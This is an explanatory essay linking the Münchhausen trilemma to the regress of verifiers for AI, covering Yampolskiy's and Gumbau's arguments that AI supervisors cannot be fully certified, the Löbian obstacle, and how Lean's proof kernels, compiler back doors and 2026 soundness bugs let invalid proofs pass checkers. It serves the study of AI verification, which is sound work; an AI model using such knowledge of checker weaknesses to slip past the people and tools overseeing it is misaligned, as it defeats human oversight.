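# The Münchhausen trilemma and the regress of verifiers for AI

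## What is the Münchhausen trilemma, and how have philosophers answered it?

The Münchhausen trilemma, also called Agrippa's trilemma, is an argument in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justification. According to the argument, any attempt to justify a claim completely ends in an infinite regress of reasons, a circle or an arbitrary stop. The German philosopher Hans Albert gave the argument its present name in 1968, but it goes back to the Greek sceptics, and a good part of modern epistemology is an attempt to answer it. The regress of verifiers, in which whatever checks an AI system needs a checker of its own, is a recent related problem.

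Suppose Anna says that the last train home leaves at 23:40. A friend asks how she knows, and she points to the timetable. When the friend asks how she knows the timetable is right, she says she has taken this train many times and it has always left at the printed time. That answer relies on her memory, so the friend asks about her memory too. Anna can look for a new reason each time the friend asks, in which case she never finishes. She can say that her memory must be good because it agrees with the timetable, but the timetable is what she was trying to support. Or she can say that she just trusts her memory, and then the friend may wonder why she didn't say the same about the train at the start. The trilemma concerns the support for a claim, and a poorly supported claim can still be true, so Anna may be right about the train.

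### From Agrippa to Albert

The classic ancient statement is in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a physician of the 2nd or 3rd century CE. He was a Pyrrhonist, one of a line of sceptics who suspended judgment and reported that peace of mind followed. Sextus lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, and credits them only to "more recent skeptics". The biographer Diogenes Laertius links them to Agrippa, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* explains.

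One of the modes starts from disputes that people cannot settle, and another from the way a thing looks different depending on who observes it and in what conditions. The other three deal with reasons. In the mode of regress, whatever someone offers in support of a claim needs support of its own, without end. In the mode of hypothesis, the speaker assumes something without proof. In the reciprocal mode, the support for a claim depends on the claim itself. Regress, hypothesis and reciprocity make up the trilemma, and Machuca (2015), in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, points out that they work only in combination, since a thinker who escapes one falls into another.

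Scholars dispute whether the argument also needs disagreement. Jonathan Barnes regards disagreement as a psychological aid, since the sceptic can ask for reasons even where everyone agrees. Machuca accepts that the sceptic can ask, but notes that quite a few epistemologists consider the question illegitimate until somebody has raised a concrete challenge. On their view, Anna need not answer her friend until the friend has a reason to doubt the timetable, such as a well-informed traveller who says 23:20. Machuca also argues that the Pyrrhonists borrowed their standards of justification from their opponents and did not endorse them. The objection that sceptics contradict themselves by relying on an argument therefore fails.

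Karl Popper took a different version of the trilemma from Jakob Friedrich Fries, a German philosopher of the generation after Kant. Fries argued in 1828 that if people refuse to accept scientific statements dogmatically, and let only statements justify statements, they face an endless regress. He avoided the regress by holding that sense experience gives immediate knowledge. In *Logik der Forschung* (1935), Popper called this third option, beside dogmatism and regress, psychologism. He did not think that experience could justify a statement either. In his account, scientists stop testing at "basic statements", which report that an observable event is happening at a certain place and time. Popper granted that this involves some dogmatism, regress and psychology, but considered them harmless because nobody uses them to justify the basic statements.

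Albert's *Traktat über kritische Vernunft* (1968; in English *Treatise on Critical Reason*, 1985) replaces the psychologism in Fries and Popper's version of the trilemma with a logical circle. Albert treats the appeal to immediate experience as another form of dogmatism. Havlík (2025), in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*, finds it strange that Albert dedicated the book to Popper but never discussed Popper's use of Fries, whom Albert mentions only in a footnote.

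Albert's *Traktat über kritische Vernunft* criticizes the principle of sufficient justification, the rule that a rational person looks for adequate grounds for every claim. In a review of the book, Wigand Siebel observes that Albert takes this to mean perfect grounds, and much of the argument depends on that reading. Anyone who demands such grounds for every claim must also demand them for the grounds themselves, which starts a regress that nobody can carry out in practice. Arguing in a circle is logically faulty. Stopping is feasible, but it suspends the principle at a point of one's own choosing.

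Albert judges premises that seem self-evident the same way. He compares appealing to them with ending the search for causes by introducing something that causes itself. The trilemma is named after Baron Münchhausen, the teller of tall tales. According to Havlík, Albert did not specify in his 1968 book which of the Baron's predicaments he had in mind, but in 1982 he compared philosophers who seek ultimate foundations to the Baron, who claimed to have pulled himself and his horse out of a mire by his own hair.

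Havlík also doubts that there are three distinct horns, since a circle is a regress that returns to an earlier claim. For this reason, two of Popper's followers, W. W. Bartley and David Miller, work with a dilemma between regress and a dogmatic stop. Havlík adds that some claims, and perhaps all, need more than one reason, so the reasons branch and multiply at every level. Claims are no easier to justify if there are only two horns or if the reasons branch.

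### Four answers and the premises they reject

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* turns the trilemma into an argument with numbered steps. A *basic* justified belief has justification that does not come from other beliefs. An *inferentially* justified belief gets at least part of its justification from other beliefs. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. Every justified belief is either basic or inferentially justified.
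2. There are no basic justified beliefs.
3. So every justified belief gets its justification from a chain of beliefs.
4. Every such chain is endless, contains a circle or contains an unjustified belief.
5. An endless chain justifies nothing.
6. A circular chain justifies nothing.
7. A chain that contains an unjustified belief justifies nothing.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

Step 1 follows from the definitions, step 3 from steps 1 and 2, and step 4 lists the only forms justification can take if there are no basic beliefs. Philosophers have rejected each of the other steps (2, 5, 6 and 7).

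Foundationalists reject step 2. They hold that experience can justify a belief without being a belief itself. For example, people who know the Müller-Lyer illusion still see its two equal lines as unequal, but don't believe that they are. Traditional foundationalists allow experience to justify only beliefs about experience, such as "I seem to see a tomato". Moderate foundationalists also let it justify beliefs about the world, such as "there is a tomato in front of me", and accept that such beliefs may be false. Both face the hard question of why an experience should justify anything. Some answer that this is a basic fact with no further explanation. Others appeal to what the believer would accept after deep reflection. Externalists say that an experience justifies a belief when experiences of that kind are reliably connected with the truth, whether or not the believer can tell.

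Coherentists reject step 6. They hold that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by being part of a coherent system. Support can then run in both directions, as between Anna's memory and the timetable. In the standard objection, two people, one reading and one swimming, swap their entire systems of beliefs. Each system is as coherent as before, yet the reader now believes that she is swimming. Coherentists have replied that an acceptable system must include beliefs about the believer's current experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether this answers the objection.

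Infinitists, the best known being Peter Klein, reject step 5. Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs, but infinitists reply that a person only needs to have further reasons available when asked. The more serious difficulty is explaining where the justification comes from, because if one unjustified belief cannot support another, it is hard to see how a longer chain of them could.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rejection of step 7 "positism" and traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. Positists think that chains of reasons end in posits, which nothing justifies but which people may still properly start from. Some positists let the posits vary with time and society. For example, "no one has been to the moon" was once a posit, but later it plainly could not be. Others, such as Crispin Wright, look for assumptions without which nobody could justify anything,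 for instance that no evil demon is deceiving me. The sceptic replies that needing to assume something is not evidence that it is true.

Many recent theories combine these positions by mixing foundations with coherence. Step 8 is that nobody has any justification at all, while Albert concludes only that nobody reaches a *secure* foundation. A traditional foundationalist who allows only strict deduction from the foundations would have an answer to Albert, because on that view no justified belief is ever false. Many contemporary epistemologists consider that consequence a reason to reject the view. A moderate foundationalist who accepts that justified beliefs can be false rejects step 2 but does not refute Albert's conclusion.

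### Albert's answer and Apel's objection

Albert recalls in *Moje verze kritického racionalismu* (2025) that after the war he accepted for a time the philosophy of Hugo Dingler, who defended an ultimate justification for all scientific statements. In the *Traktat*, Albert uses Dingler as a warning, arguing that people can always make themselves certain of something by rejecting all criticism of it, but that they learn nothing about the world this way.

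His own answer is to give up the demand for sufficient justification, which produces the trilemma, and to test claims critically instead. That means treating every claim as a hypothesis, looking for alternatives to it, and exposing it to situations in which it could fail. This is fallibilism, the view that we can hold well-tested beliefs without being certain of them, and the wider programme is called critical rationalism. On this view, Anna should stop searching for a final reason to believe the timetable and ask what would show it to be wrong. She should look at the departure board and keep her belief for as long as it passes such tests.

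Siebel objects that a test needs a standard. If Albert names one, such as explanatory power, a critic can ask for its justification and the trilemma returns. If Albert declines to justify it, he has simply made a decision, which is his own word for the choice between justification and testing. Popper had once conceded as much, describing his rationalism as resting on an irrational faith in reason. He later accepted Bartley's view that critical rationalism needs no such exception. Albert agreed, and treated the principle of testing as a hypothesis that critics can compare with its rivals. This makes the choice of testing more than a bare decision, but it does less to explain why surviving a test should make anyone more willing to rely on a claim.

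The most sustained attack on the trilemma came from Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who studied what people must already accept in order to argue at all. Apel (1976), in *El problema de la fundamentación filosófica última desde una pragmática trascendental*, the Spanish translation of a German essay, argues that the trilemma follows only if justification means deducing sentences from other sentences, a view that he thinks ignores the person arguing. Like Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Charles Peirce, he holds that real doubt has content only if the doubter leaves some things undoubted. He concludes that criticism cannot replace justification, because a critic needs grounds too.

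Apel then offers a test for ultimate foundations. Something is a presupposition of argument if I cannot deny it without contradicting myself and cannot deduce it without assuming it. His main example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which he interprets following the logician Jaakko Hintikka. On this reading, someone who asserts "I do not exist" defeats the assertion by making it. Apel also counts among the presuppositions a minimal logic and the existence of a real world and a community of speakers. Finally, he argues that fallibilism undermines itself as the liar paradox does, because if the principle that everything is fallible is itself fallible, then it is not fallible, and vice versa.

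Albert replied several times. He called the liar charge baseless, and he seems to be right about that. A liar sentence is false if it is true, but a principle that *might* be false can still be true, so a fallibilist can consistently say "I may be wrong about this too". Apel and his ally Wolfgang Kuhlmann claimed to find the presuppositions from a special reflective standpoint, which Albert saw as a device for protecting favoured beliefs from criticism. This objection is less convincing against "I exist", which no speaker can sensibly deny, than against the richer items on Apel's list. The need for arguers to assume a community of speakers shows something about arguing, but, as the sceptic replied to the positists, an assumption can be unavoidable and still lack evidence. Even if every item on the list were certain, nobody could deduce ordinary facts, such as train times, from them.

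### Epistemic circularity

Externalists hold that reliable sources justify beliefs whether or not anyone has checked them, which would stop the regress early. The difficulty is how anyone could find out which sources are reliable. William Alston gave the name *epistemic circularity* to defending a source's reliability with evidence from that same source. His main example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, is a track-record argument for sense perception. An investigator collects many perceptual beliefs, finds that nearly all of them are true, and concludes by induction that perception is reliable. The argument is circular because the investigator has to use perception to check whether each belief is true.

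This differs from an ordinary logical circle because the conclusion does not appear among the premises. Alston accepted that such an argument can justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, and reliability is enough for justification, then the premises are justified, and so is the conclusion drawn from them by induction. But he also saw that the argument does not help anyone tell which sources deserve trust, since a believer in crystal balls can equally say that if the ball is reliable, its record will show it. Alston thought that no argument for the reliability of a basic source, whether perception, memory or reasoning, could do better.

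Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne illustrates the problem. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes her reasoning day by day. On Day One the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was correct. On Day Two it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes another correct reading. By the end of Day Ten she has recorded no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge. She checked each reading only against a belief she had formed from that same reading, so a gauge with a stuck needle would also have passed her test.

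Stewart Cohen discusses a principle that seems to rule this out: a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Theories that reject the principle, including reliabilism, allow that Roxanne knows on the first day that her tank is full. The next steps then seem reasonable. If she knows what the tank holds and what the gauge reads, she can tell that they match, and ten matches out of ten are decent inductive evidence that the gauge is reliable. Without the principle, then, someone can too easily use a source's own outputs to establish that the source is reliable.

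Cohen's wording, however, does not say which knowledge must come first. A coherentist can hold that Roxanne comes to know the fuel level and the reliability of the gauge at the same moment, once her beliefs fit together. On that view, her ten days of "testing" succeed. To rule this out, the principle must require that she know the gauge is reliable *before* she learns anything from it.

The stronger version starts a regress. To know that a source is reliable, a person must first know that some of its outputs are true. She cannot yet learn this from the source itself, so she needs a second source, but she must first know that it is reliable, and for that she needs a third. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has infinitely many sources, so she eventually returns to one she has already used, and this time the circle is plainly a logical one. Her only alternative is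 to stop. Thomas Reid, in the 18th century, stopped at common sense, which he thought tells us directly that our faculties are reliable. Wright stops at an "entitlement" to trust them without evidence. Critics reply that common sense would itself have to be shown to be reliable, and that Wright has shown at most that trusting our faculties is practical. The strong principle therefore brings back all three horns of the trilemma, for sources instead of beliefs.

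Barnett nevertheless defends a principle close to Cohen's strong one, but about justification rather than knowledge. Under his principle, a person may trust a source only if they already have justification for believing it reliable. He argues that Roxanne's mistake is trusting an unverified gauge in the first place, and that she would make the same mistake if she used the gauge to plan a trip, because the later steps in her reasoning are hard to fault. If she may believe on Day One that the tank is full, she can hardly refuse to believe that the gauge was right that day, or, after ten such days, that it is reliable. Barnett describes the principle's lessons as pessimistic when people apply it to their own eyes and memory.

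An ordinary driver can do better than this by draining the tank, pouring in ten litres from a marked can and seeing whether the fuel gauge moves as it should. The check relies on the can and her eyesight, neither of which she has verified first, but it would still expose a stuck gauge. Sense perception as a whole can't be checked this way, because we have nothing independent of it to check it against.

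## How does Yampolskiy argue that AI cannot be verified, and does it follow?

A driver who tests her fuel gauge with a marked can has not tested the can. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers what follows if every check needs a further check. He writes about *verifiers*: people, programs or institutions that check whether a proof, program or AI system is as claimed. In paraphrase, his argument from 2016 runs:

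1. We can trust a proof only as far as we trust the verifier that checked it.
2. The verifier may be faulty, so it needs a verifier of its own, which needs another, and so on without end.
3. More checking makes it more probable that the proof is correct, but the probability never reaches 100%.
4. Checking software is a special case of checking proofs, so the same holds for software.
5. An AI system is software, and it can also serve as a verifier.
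6. So nobody can fully verify an AI system, which makes it unverifiable "and so potentially unsafe".

Yampolskiy regards the regress of verifiers as mathematical folklore and wanted to give other researchers something to cite. He credits earlier writers who described it. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer wrote that anyone who tries to prove how a program will behave on a physical machine must ask how to verify the verifying programs. Cristian Calude, Elena Calude and Solomon Marcus pointed out that mathematicians eventually run out of agents to check a proof, and that all of the agents could have made a mistake. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared the problem to Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. Yampolskiy adds a classification of verifiers and extends the regress from proofs to AI.

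### Three kinds of verifier and the three horns

Yampolskiy sorts verifiers by what they check, what they are (a mathematician, the mathematical community, a program, an AI system) and their special properties. These properties include counterparts to all three horns of the Münchhausen trilemma.

A *meta-verifier* is a hypothetical verifier that can check other verifiers. Since it is a verifier too, it also needs checking, which leads to the regress.

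A *self-verifier* checks itself, which is the circular case of the trilemma. Yampolskiy notes that people often suggest self-verifiers to avoid the regress, but that an error in one could make it report that it is correct. Roxanne's gauge had the same weakness. He also mentions the limits that Gödel's incompleteness theorem places on such a verifier. A consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give little assurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

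An *axiomatically correct verifier* is one that people accept without justification, like an axiom, and that need not reveal how it reaches its verdicts. It corresponds to the arbitrary stop in the Münchhausen trilemma. Yampolskiy observes that a real chain of verifiers typically ends with one person, whose inner workings nobody can verify with current technology. In practice, that person serves as the axiomatically correct verifier.

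Yampolskiy does not draw this comparison. His published text does not mention Agrippa or Albert, and the preprint's reference list includes neither. Morandín-Ahuerma (2026), in *Agrippa's Trilemma Revisited*, cites Albert and applies the trilemma to the outputs of AI models, but not to chains of verifiers. His clearest example of circular justification is a recommendation system that influences what people watch, whose operators then count what people watch as evidence that the recommendations were good. Like Albert, he does not require a final foundation. He would accept an output as justified if the model is stable under small disturbances, if people validate it from outside and if they can correct or suspend it.

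### Does the conclusion follow?

Step 1 is true of a single verifier but not of several. If two mathematicians independently check a proof and both find it correct, we can reasonably trust the proof more than we trust either of them. Yampolskiy agrees that confidence grows with the number of independent verifiers. This makes the regress less threatening than it looks, because the second mathematician can check the proof without checking the other mathematician first, and her opinion is some evidence even if nobody has verified her.

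This objection doesn't refute step 3, since any number of mathematicians could all be wrong. But step 3 applies to every device that checks anything. A pocket calculator can verify sums, so by steps 5 and 6 it too is unverifiable and potentially unsafe. Yet Yampolskiy grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that a static tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code with current tools and is fully controllable, explainable and safe. By Yampolskiy's 2016 standard, whoever or whatever read that source code would need a verifier first. No program can be verified beyond any possible error, but some can be verified in the sense engineers usually mean, and we can't tell from the regress whether advanced AI systems can be among them.

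We also can't infer much from the regress about how much confidence people can reach short of 100%. Yampolskiy suggests that probabilistic verification should give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". That is too optimistic if the verifiers share a blind spot. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of the errors it could detect, independently of the others, and 2% of all errors are invisible to every verifier. One verifier then leaves 11.8% of the errors (2% plus a tenth of the other 98%). Two leave about 3%, and three leave about 2.1%. With *n* verifiers, the share left is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ, which never falls below 2%.

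The probability that a given proof is wrong also depends on how common errors are. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. If exactly a third of proofs contain one error each, a proof that passes one checker has a 5.6% chance of being wrong. After three checkers the chance is about 1%, and adding more checkers of the same kind leaves it at about 1%.

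If the *specification*, the exact statement of what is to be proved, contains a mistake, every checker that works from it would likewise miss that mistake. The checkers' records would not reveal the 2%, because nobody flags those errors. A fourth checker of the same kind would therefore help much less than one that works differently and may catch some of them. This is a more serious practical problem than the missing certainty in step 3, but both problems affect calculators as well as AI.

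### Capability against control

Yampolskiy needs a further premise to show that AI is especially hard to verify. He proposes that capability and control form a "conjugate pair", in which increasing one reduces the other, so more generally intelligent systems would be less predictable, controllable and verifiable. He compares this pair to position and momentum in quantum mechanics, and to consistency and completeness in logic. The limits in those cases are theorems with precisely defined terms. Yampolskiy gives no measure of capability or control, so his pair is a conjecture by analogy.

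Yampolskiy supports his claim with remarks from other researchers. Gerwin Klein, a specialist in formal verification, said that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. But people can prove limits on behaviour they cannot predict. The programmers of a strong chess engine don't know which moves it will choose, yet they could still prove that it never makes an illegal one. Yampolskiy gets better support from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who warned that engineers may be unable even to list the features of the environment that matter to an AI system. A chess engine only has to handle chess positions, but the makers of a more general system have to say what safe behaviour would be in many more kinds of situation.

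*The Alignment Trap* (2025) later defends the trade-off with five separate lines of proof, each supposed to show that alignment is impossible. It also includes a theorem that, under general conditions, extends impossibility results about perfect safety to cases where a small error rate is acceptable. Those conditions matter, because the extension fails for some simple results. For example, no number of tests can show that a machine never fails, but 300 random tests without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 1% of cases like the ones tested. This is less reassuring for a very capable system, which may later face situations that nobody thought to include in the tests.

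Yampolskiy also insists on certainty because of what could go wrong. In 2020 he concedes that we can hope for *safer* AI, but argues that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake, where he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and expects that we will get only one chance to control it. His demand for certainty is a judgment about which risks are acceptable, and it does not follow from the regress. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe is much better than a 10% risk, although neither is zero. A 0.1% risk every year does add up to almost 10% over a century, which is a good reason to demand very low risks, but not to treat every risk above zero as equally unacceptable.

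Since nobody can meet the demand for certainty, Albert replaces it with criticism, while Yampolskiy keeps it for the most dangerous systems and concludes that they fail. He accepts less than certainty for his own argument, noting in the preprint that it too is subject to unverifiability and so is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

### Gumbau's tower of supervisors

In June 2026 Gumbau published a theorem that formalizes Yampolskiy's regress. It builds on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 and which concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always correctly report whether the program has it.

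The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a procedure that could tell whether any given program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether some program M stops, they could write a new program that runs M and then sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts lists correctly if and only if M stops. The procedure for recognizing sorting programs would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

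Gumbau applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. For a wide class of rewriting rules, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its status as safe or unsafe will stay the same after its next rewrite. Gumbau then considers a tower of systems with an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system of unrestricted scope, at the bottom. A second system supervises the AGI, a third supervises the second, and so on.

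Gumbau assumes that each supervisor is as general as the system below it, because a weaker supervisor would see only part of that system's behaviour. Someone could then construct a rewrite of the system that changes nothing in that part but introduces a violation elsewhere. Gumbau argues that to see everything, the supervisor must be *Turing-complete*, or able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. But a Turing-complete supervisor that rewrites itself falls under the same theorem as the AGI. No algorithm can decide in general whether it will go on supervising correctly, and adding another supervisor raises the same problem. A finite tower of supervisors therefore has an uncertified system at the top, and an infinite tower has the problem at every level.

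This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Programmers have proved, for example, that certain sorting programs always sort correctly. The supervisor at the top of a given tower may likewise have features that allow someone to prove it will keep working. Gumbau proves that no algorithm can settle the matter for every possible supervisor, then wrongly infers that no individual supervisor can be certified.

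A second gap is that the argument about weak supervisors gives a reason to make them general but not to let them rewrite themselves, and the theorem requires both. The people in charge of the tower could freeze the supervisors' code. Gumbau accepts that a certificate can stay valid once a system stops changing, and that the theorem does not apply if the system's makers allow only a small, fixed set of harmless changes.

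Gumbau also grants that anyone can in principle check a fixed, finite system by going through all its possible states, but this may take far too long. Chess, for example, has too many positions for anyone to search, even though the number is finite. Gumbau separately warns developers who settle for statistical tests and repeat them after every change. For any finite set of tests, there could be a system that passes all of them and misbehaves on the next case. Gumbau says that whether a real system ever does so is an empirical question.

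### Must a checker be as powerful as what it checks?

The case for equally powerful supervisors depends on how they work. Gumbau defines a limited supervisor as one that bases its verdict only on the behaviour it observes and can observe only finitely many cases. A supervisor that reads the program is not limited in this way. For example, anyone who reads a program that doubles whole numbers can prove that the result is always even, although nobody could test it on every number.

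Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it, as with a large sudoku. Yampolskiy's classification includes verifiers that quickly check a proposed solution to a hard problem. Gumbau discusses a similar arrangement for AI, in which the system must prove that an action is safe before taking it. The checker can then be simple and fast, like the small kernels that proof assistants rely on. The drawback is that the AI may be unable to take a safe action if the proof would be too complicated for the checker.

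So a checker need not match the general ability of the system it checks, but it does need a precise statement of what "safe" means and either a program it can analyse or a proof it can follow. Neural networks are hard to analyse. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that when an AI system must behave well on unlimited inputs, no verification procedure can be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one; the first version, from March 2026, called this generality) and tractable (it runs in a reasonable time) all at once. Any two of these properties can be achieved together, whereas each of the three horns of Albert's trilemma is a failure. Agarwal also notes that current language models have limited memory and precision, so they are not strictly Turing-complete. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to them, and the obstacle is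 the amount of computation that verification would take.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system A that never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know", and people who assume that A is accurate. They construct a program that runs A on the question of whether the program itself will stop. The program runs forever if A answers yes, and otherwise stops at once. An accurate A cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so the program stops. People who trust A can prove this, but A cannot give the correct answer. If developers extend A to cover this case, the same construction produces a new program that the extended system cannot answer correctly about. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that this is a worst case and that A could still solve a vast number of other problems. The proof also depends on the assumption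 that A is accurate. Someone who thinks A is only very probably accurate can conclude only that the program will very probably stop.

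## How do proof checkers deal with the question of who checks the checker?

Mathematicians who check proofs by computer have handled the regress of verifiers with particular care. They use a *proof assistant*, a program in which a person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking such a proof is easier than checking an AI system, because each step either follows a rule or does not. But the checker is also a program, and it may contain a *soundness bug*, an error that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. If the bug lets in a contradiction, the checker can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

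### A kernel small enough to read

Proof assistants usually leave all the checking to a *kernel*, a small program that examines every proof, so the rest of the system can be as complicated as its developers like. In Lean, the proof assistant behind much of the machine-checked mathematics of 2026, users often let search programs or AI systems find a proof. The kernel still has to check that proof in fully explicit form, and should reject it if it contains a mistake. Users therefore stop the regress at the kernel, which is a less arbitrary choice than most because anyone can read its code.

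Explicit proofs are long, and a kernel with only a few simple rules checks them slowly, so developers are tempted to add shortcuts. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, mainly to make it faster. They added arithmetic on very large numbers, direct extraction of a field from a record, and support for *nested* types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 had translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Carneiro reports that the new features introduced some soundness bugs.

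A reader who finds no mistake in the kernel's code still hasn't checked the program that runs, because a compiler first translates the code into machine instructions. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The compiler also adds this trick to every new version of itself, so the trick survives in the compiled program even after someone deletes it from the compiler's source code. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this to Lean, whose users trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath.

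### Building upwards from a simple checker

People can use a faster checker in place of a slow kernel with few rules if they can show that the faster one accepts only what the kernel could prove. Davis (2009), in *A self-verifying theorem prover*, did this with Milawa, a system with eleven levels. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. Davis considers it simple enough for mathematicians to establish its soundness in the ordinary way, by reading and discussing it. Each higher level accepts new kinds of steps, so its proofs are shorter and can take less time to check. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of the theorem provers that engineers use.

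Davis first used Level 11, without trusting it, to find a proof for each level that whenever that level accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of the same statement exists. He then used a program to translate these into lower-level proofs, so that Level 1 could check the proof about Level 2, Level 2 could check the proof about Level 3, and so on. Someone who trusts only Level 1 can therefore accept Level 2, because Level 1 has checked the proof about it, and can accept each further level up to Level 11 in the same way.

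This keeps a checker from certifying itself, but it requires a proof for every level and doesn't establish that Level 1 is sound. If Level 1 is unsound, or if the machine runs it incorrectly, the other ten levels are affected too.

### Proving the checker correct

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a second checker for Lean, written in Lean so that he can use Lean to prove things about it. It follows the official kernel closely and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, although it takes 20% to 50% longer than the kernel. Carneiro has proved that its central functions follow the rules of Lean's logic. He had not finished the proofs for the parts that handle *inductive types* (the definitions from which Lean builds numbers, lists and most other objects) or add new definitions.

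The attempt exposed a soundness bug before it was complete. Carneiro found the bug while investigating why he could not prove that one function was correct. Lean stores a number with each expression to indicate which variables still occur in the expression. In an extremely deeply nested expression, the number became too large for its allotted space, and Lean used zero instead, which means "no variables". A malicious author could use this to make Lean treat two different things as equal. Carneiro also reports an error in a technical lemma in his earlier, handwritten account of Lean's logic. He has had to turn several theorems back into conjectures, though he has another route to soundness that avoids them.

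No such project can prove everything a sceptic might want. Carneiro notes that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits any self-verifier, so Lean cannot prove its own soundness without an outside assumption. In earlier work he showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent relative to ZFC, the standard theory of sets, extended with any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that they exist. A sceptic can ask for a proof that this extended theory is consistent too, but that proof would require assumptions beyond the theory itself.

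Gödel's theorem limits proofs that a checker's rules are consistent, but people can still prove that its program follows those rules, as Davis did for the upper levels of Milawa. Programming mistakes are also the more common worry, since mathematicians have studied ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*. It affects an AI that approves a successor only after proving that anything the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI therefore cannot produce the general proof it needs to approve a successor that reasons in an equally strong system, and each generation would need a weaker system than the last.

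In October 2026 Lean's developers released con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a complete consistency proof. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, created it under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming this set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof. This isn't circular because con-leche is a different program, and a reader who distrusts the official kernel can have another kernel check the same proof.

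De Moura, who created Lean, says that con-leche is not bulletproof, because Lean's compiler or *runtime*, the software that supports a compiled program while it runs, could still contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The translated kernel, con-ron, depends on a different compiler. A user who runs both kernels will be fooled only if the same faulty proof gets past each. This is a reasonable answer to accidental compiler bugs, but it helps against Thompson's kind of sabotage only if nobody has tampered with both compilers.

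### Comparing independent kernels

A user can also check a proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and the main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If the two have different bugs, one can reject a false proof that the other accepts, so neither needs to be perfect.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, including variants of the same checker and one written in COBOL. Its downloadable test files contain 140 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, since rejecting a valid proof is only a nuisance. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs.

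Less mature entries did worse. Six of them, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof about nested types. Some of the six are clearly variants of one another, but the shared error still suggests that writing a checker in a different language does not make it fully independent, because programmers confused by the same rule can make the same mistake in Rust and in C++.

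### The bugs of summer 2026

AI systems tested these defences in July and August 2026, mostly when people used them to look for bugs. In the first case, a mild one, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), to exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

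The next bug did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was invalid, but it passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

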